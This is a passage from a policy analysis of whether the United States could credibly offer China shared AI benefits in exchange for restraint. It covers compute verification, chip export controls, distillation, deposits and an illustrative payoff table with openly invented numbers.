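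### Drawing a line and checking it

Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. For AI, the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues counts the arithmetic operations used in training, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the trained model will be. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, add that harm often depends on what people do with a model's answers. A model that finds weaknesses in computer systems can help owners repair them or attackers break in. A government that can't separate these uses will probably keep its best systems to itself, which reduces the share (s) it can offer.

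Compliance is hard to check, partly for the same reason. Patell and Guest explain that a rival would have to be confident both that the known systems cannot do anything forbidden and that there are no secret ones. But Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control if governments focused on chips and prepared their methods early.

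Aarne and Petrie propose adding a security processor to AI chips that could prove how much computing a developer had used to train a model without revealing the model itself. This would ease the conflict between openness and safety that hindered the Baruch Plan. Each side would still suspect the other of hiding a back door in the processor, so Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two, one from each bloc, and having the device lock if their outputs differ.

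Patell and Guest cite an estimate that such chips could take several years to develop. The chips would also not solve the problem of secret data centres, and an enemy could still use a list of the known ones to decide where to strike.

### Copying a model and cutting off a customer

A trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it. Companies can also learn from a rival's model by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. American officials have accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of doing this with American models.

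Distillation weakens an offer of access because a country that can already learn from the leader's products will give up less for access, and because the leader will be more reluctant to share. But copying can also make a promise more reliable, since no government can take back a file stored on the recipient's own computers. Giving away model weights would be as irreversible as France's publication of plutonium extraction methods in 1955.

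Access to chips and data centres is much easier to withdraw, and American policy changed direction in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 chips and their equivalents to China. The bureau began judging these sales case by case. In the six months to May, the government approved exports of 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the number requested.

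Few of the Nvidia H200 chips approved for export to China had arrived by July. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that an American official had told Congress of only a "very small quantity".

On 16 November, as President Trump left to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, his administration tightened the controls. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for licences to receive advanced chips. The Straits Times, in *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), expected this to hurt Chinese companies that train their models in overseas data centres. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the summit left the disputes over chips unresolved.

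Washington had not promised China these chips in return for restraint, so it broke no bargain. But Beijing saw one administration loosen and then tighten the rules within a year, and would have good reason to assign a low q to any ten-year promise of access. The power to cut off supply is useful because it lets the giver withhold the technology from a recipient that cheats, but the recipient also needs some protection in case the giver breaks its promise.

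### No obvious point at which to stop

Additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country has enough to retaliate after a surprise attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar plateau for AI. A country that falls behind may therefore never feel it has enough, which keeps C, the value of competing, high. Aarne and Petrie add that AI can speed up AI research, so a small lead could grow until nobody else could catch up.

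The AI Frontiers commentary's claim that AI gains value gradually is encouraging, because if each improvement shifts the balance of power only slightly, rivals can trade in small steps. In Fearon's and Powell's models, small shifts are much less likely than sudden ones to cause a breakdown. The commentary accepts that a breakthrough to superintelligence could change this by giving one country a lasting advantage.

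Patell and Guest stress that nobody knows whether a decisive advantage is possible. This uncertainty could make a promise easier to believe, because a rival that expects to catch up needs the promise to hold for only a few years.

### Could a better offer avoid the old problems?

Sharing benefits from the start would shorten the wait and leave the giver less chance to change its mind. The technology exchange that Stafford and Trager devised works this way, and Belfield's proposed chip agreement would give countries access as soon as they qualified. But a recipient could take the first benefits and keep competing in secret.

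Early payment is also weak evidence of what the giver will do later. Patell and Guest explain that a country planning to exploit its lead has even more reason than an honest one to keep its rivals calm, so it would pay at least as readily.

Forethought proposes giving allies ownership shares, which would fix each ally's portion in advance and give it some say in the project. A rival's shares in an American project, though, would be protected only by American law, and the US government could freeze them during a crisis. Aarne and Petrie describe a stronger form of control, in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing, so a country that fell behind would keep its bargaining power. But either bloc could use this power to cripple the other's economy, or secretly get around the controls and end up with the only working AI.

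Patell and Guest, like Justen, suggest forfeitable deposits held by a third party. Deposits address the commitment problem directly, but Patell and Guest find it hard to set the right amount. A deposit of $300 billion would be 1 per cent of a $30 trillion economy, but only 0.1 per cent if AI made that economy ten times larger. They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows. A country that is ready to attack its rival might also be able to seize the deposit, and if the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, the owner can wait until then to break its promise.

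Patell and Guest propose addressing the waiting problem by putting the leading country's own chips in a place it does not control. The country could still use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the country broke its promise. The consultants behind the Baruch Plan similarly proposed spreading nuclear plants around the world. If the host is a rival, however, it may seize the chips to train its own models. A remote lock would prevent this, but it would also let the owner withdraw any computing power it had promised to share.

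Matched steps would avoid the lopsided order of the Baruch Plan. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China begin by telling each other where their major data centres are and what their AI can do. Each step has to be small enough that a country can recover if the other stops. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that a pause holds only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. If detecting cheating and catching up takes six months, but a country that cheats could gain a decisive lead in four, the agreement is unlikely to last.

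The last remedy is to share only benefits that do not add to a competitor's military power. Dennis and colleagues give the example of data for avoiding satellite collisions, and Justen suggests AI systems useful mainly for defence. The safest benefits may be too small to persuade a major power to stop, and even savings on medical care can free money for weapons.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that joint safety research might succeed even if agreements to limit AI fail. But Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz reviews, found that sharing the more complex technologies required great trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Joint research on AI may face the same problem.

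### Testing an imagined offer to China

Suppose the United States asks China to stop training larger models for ten years and promises it 30 per cent of AI's later gains. If those gains are worth 100, China's share is 30. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, a payment of 30 in ten years is worth about 18 today. If China sees a 20 per cent chance of being paid, the promise is worth about 3.6 to it today.

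The numbers in this example are invented. In the first version of the offer, the United States continues its own work, which makes China less safe, so R is −5. China expects competing to be worth 15. The second version adds chips and access to models, worth 6, after one year. Beijing thinks they have an 80 per cent chance of arriving, so they add 4.6. In the third version, both countries stop and can check on each other, which raises R to 10.

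| Offer | Early benefits | Later share | Safety (R) | Total | China's answer (C = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only China stops; payment in ten years | 0 | 3.6 | −5 | −1.4 | Refuse |
| Only China stops; some benefits after one year | 4.6 | 3.6 | −5 | 3.2 | Refuse |
| Both stop, with the same benefits | 4.6 | 3.6 | 10 | 18.2 | Accept |
| Both stop, with no shared wealth | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | Refuse |

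The first offer would fail even if Beijing were certain of being paid, because the total would be only about 13. A larger prize might not help either, because China would be competing for the same prize. If AI's gains, the value of competing and the danger from a rival all grew tenfold, China would give the same answers. Drexler would object that extra wealth matters less to a country that is already rich, but this objection has little force if Beijing mainly cares about its power relative to Washington's.

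Shared wealth persuades China to accept the third offer, but only because safety already brings the total close to the 15 China needs. If safety were worth 5 instead of 10, China would refuse unless the early benefits were worth about 8.4 instead of 6. A joint halt might also delay AI's gains, and without the later share the third offer would be worth 14.6, slightly too little for China to accept.

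The United States would have to pass a similar test. It would both give up its lead and pay, so the safety it gained from a Chinese halt would probably have to be worth more to it than the halt was worth to China.

### Fear instead of wealth

Some people think that governments will stop only when they believe that continuing could destroy them too, whatever wealth they are offered. Scher and colleagues base their draft treaty on this shared danger. If, for example, a continued race carried a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which China would lose 100, and a joint halt removed that risk, R would rise by 10. The last offer in the table would then be worth 20, and China would accept it without being paid anything.

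Nuclear history offers some support for this view. In Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that a broad agreement on AI is likely until the major powers reach a similar understanding.

The United States and China have taken small steps without any promise of shared wealth. In September, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two countries had agreed to talk about AI's risks. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither step requires either country to stop developing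 more powerful AI, so they are weak evidence that fear can produce that much restraint.

A government that fears the technology itself has a reason to stop if its rival stops too, but one that mainly fears its rival has a reason to race. Patell and Guest warn that it might even attack to keep its rival from gaining a decisive lead. In 1946 Soviet leaders feared an American monopoly on atomic energy more than atomic energy itself.

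Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone what atomic bombs could do, while the dangers of AI may not be so visible before governments have to act. Even with that evidence, the superpowers took more than two decades to agree on the NPT, which let them keep their bombs.
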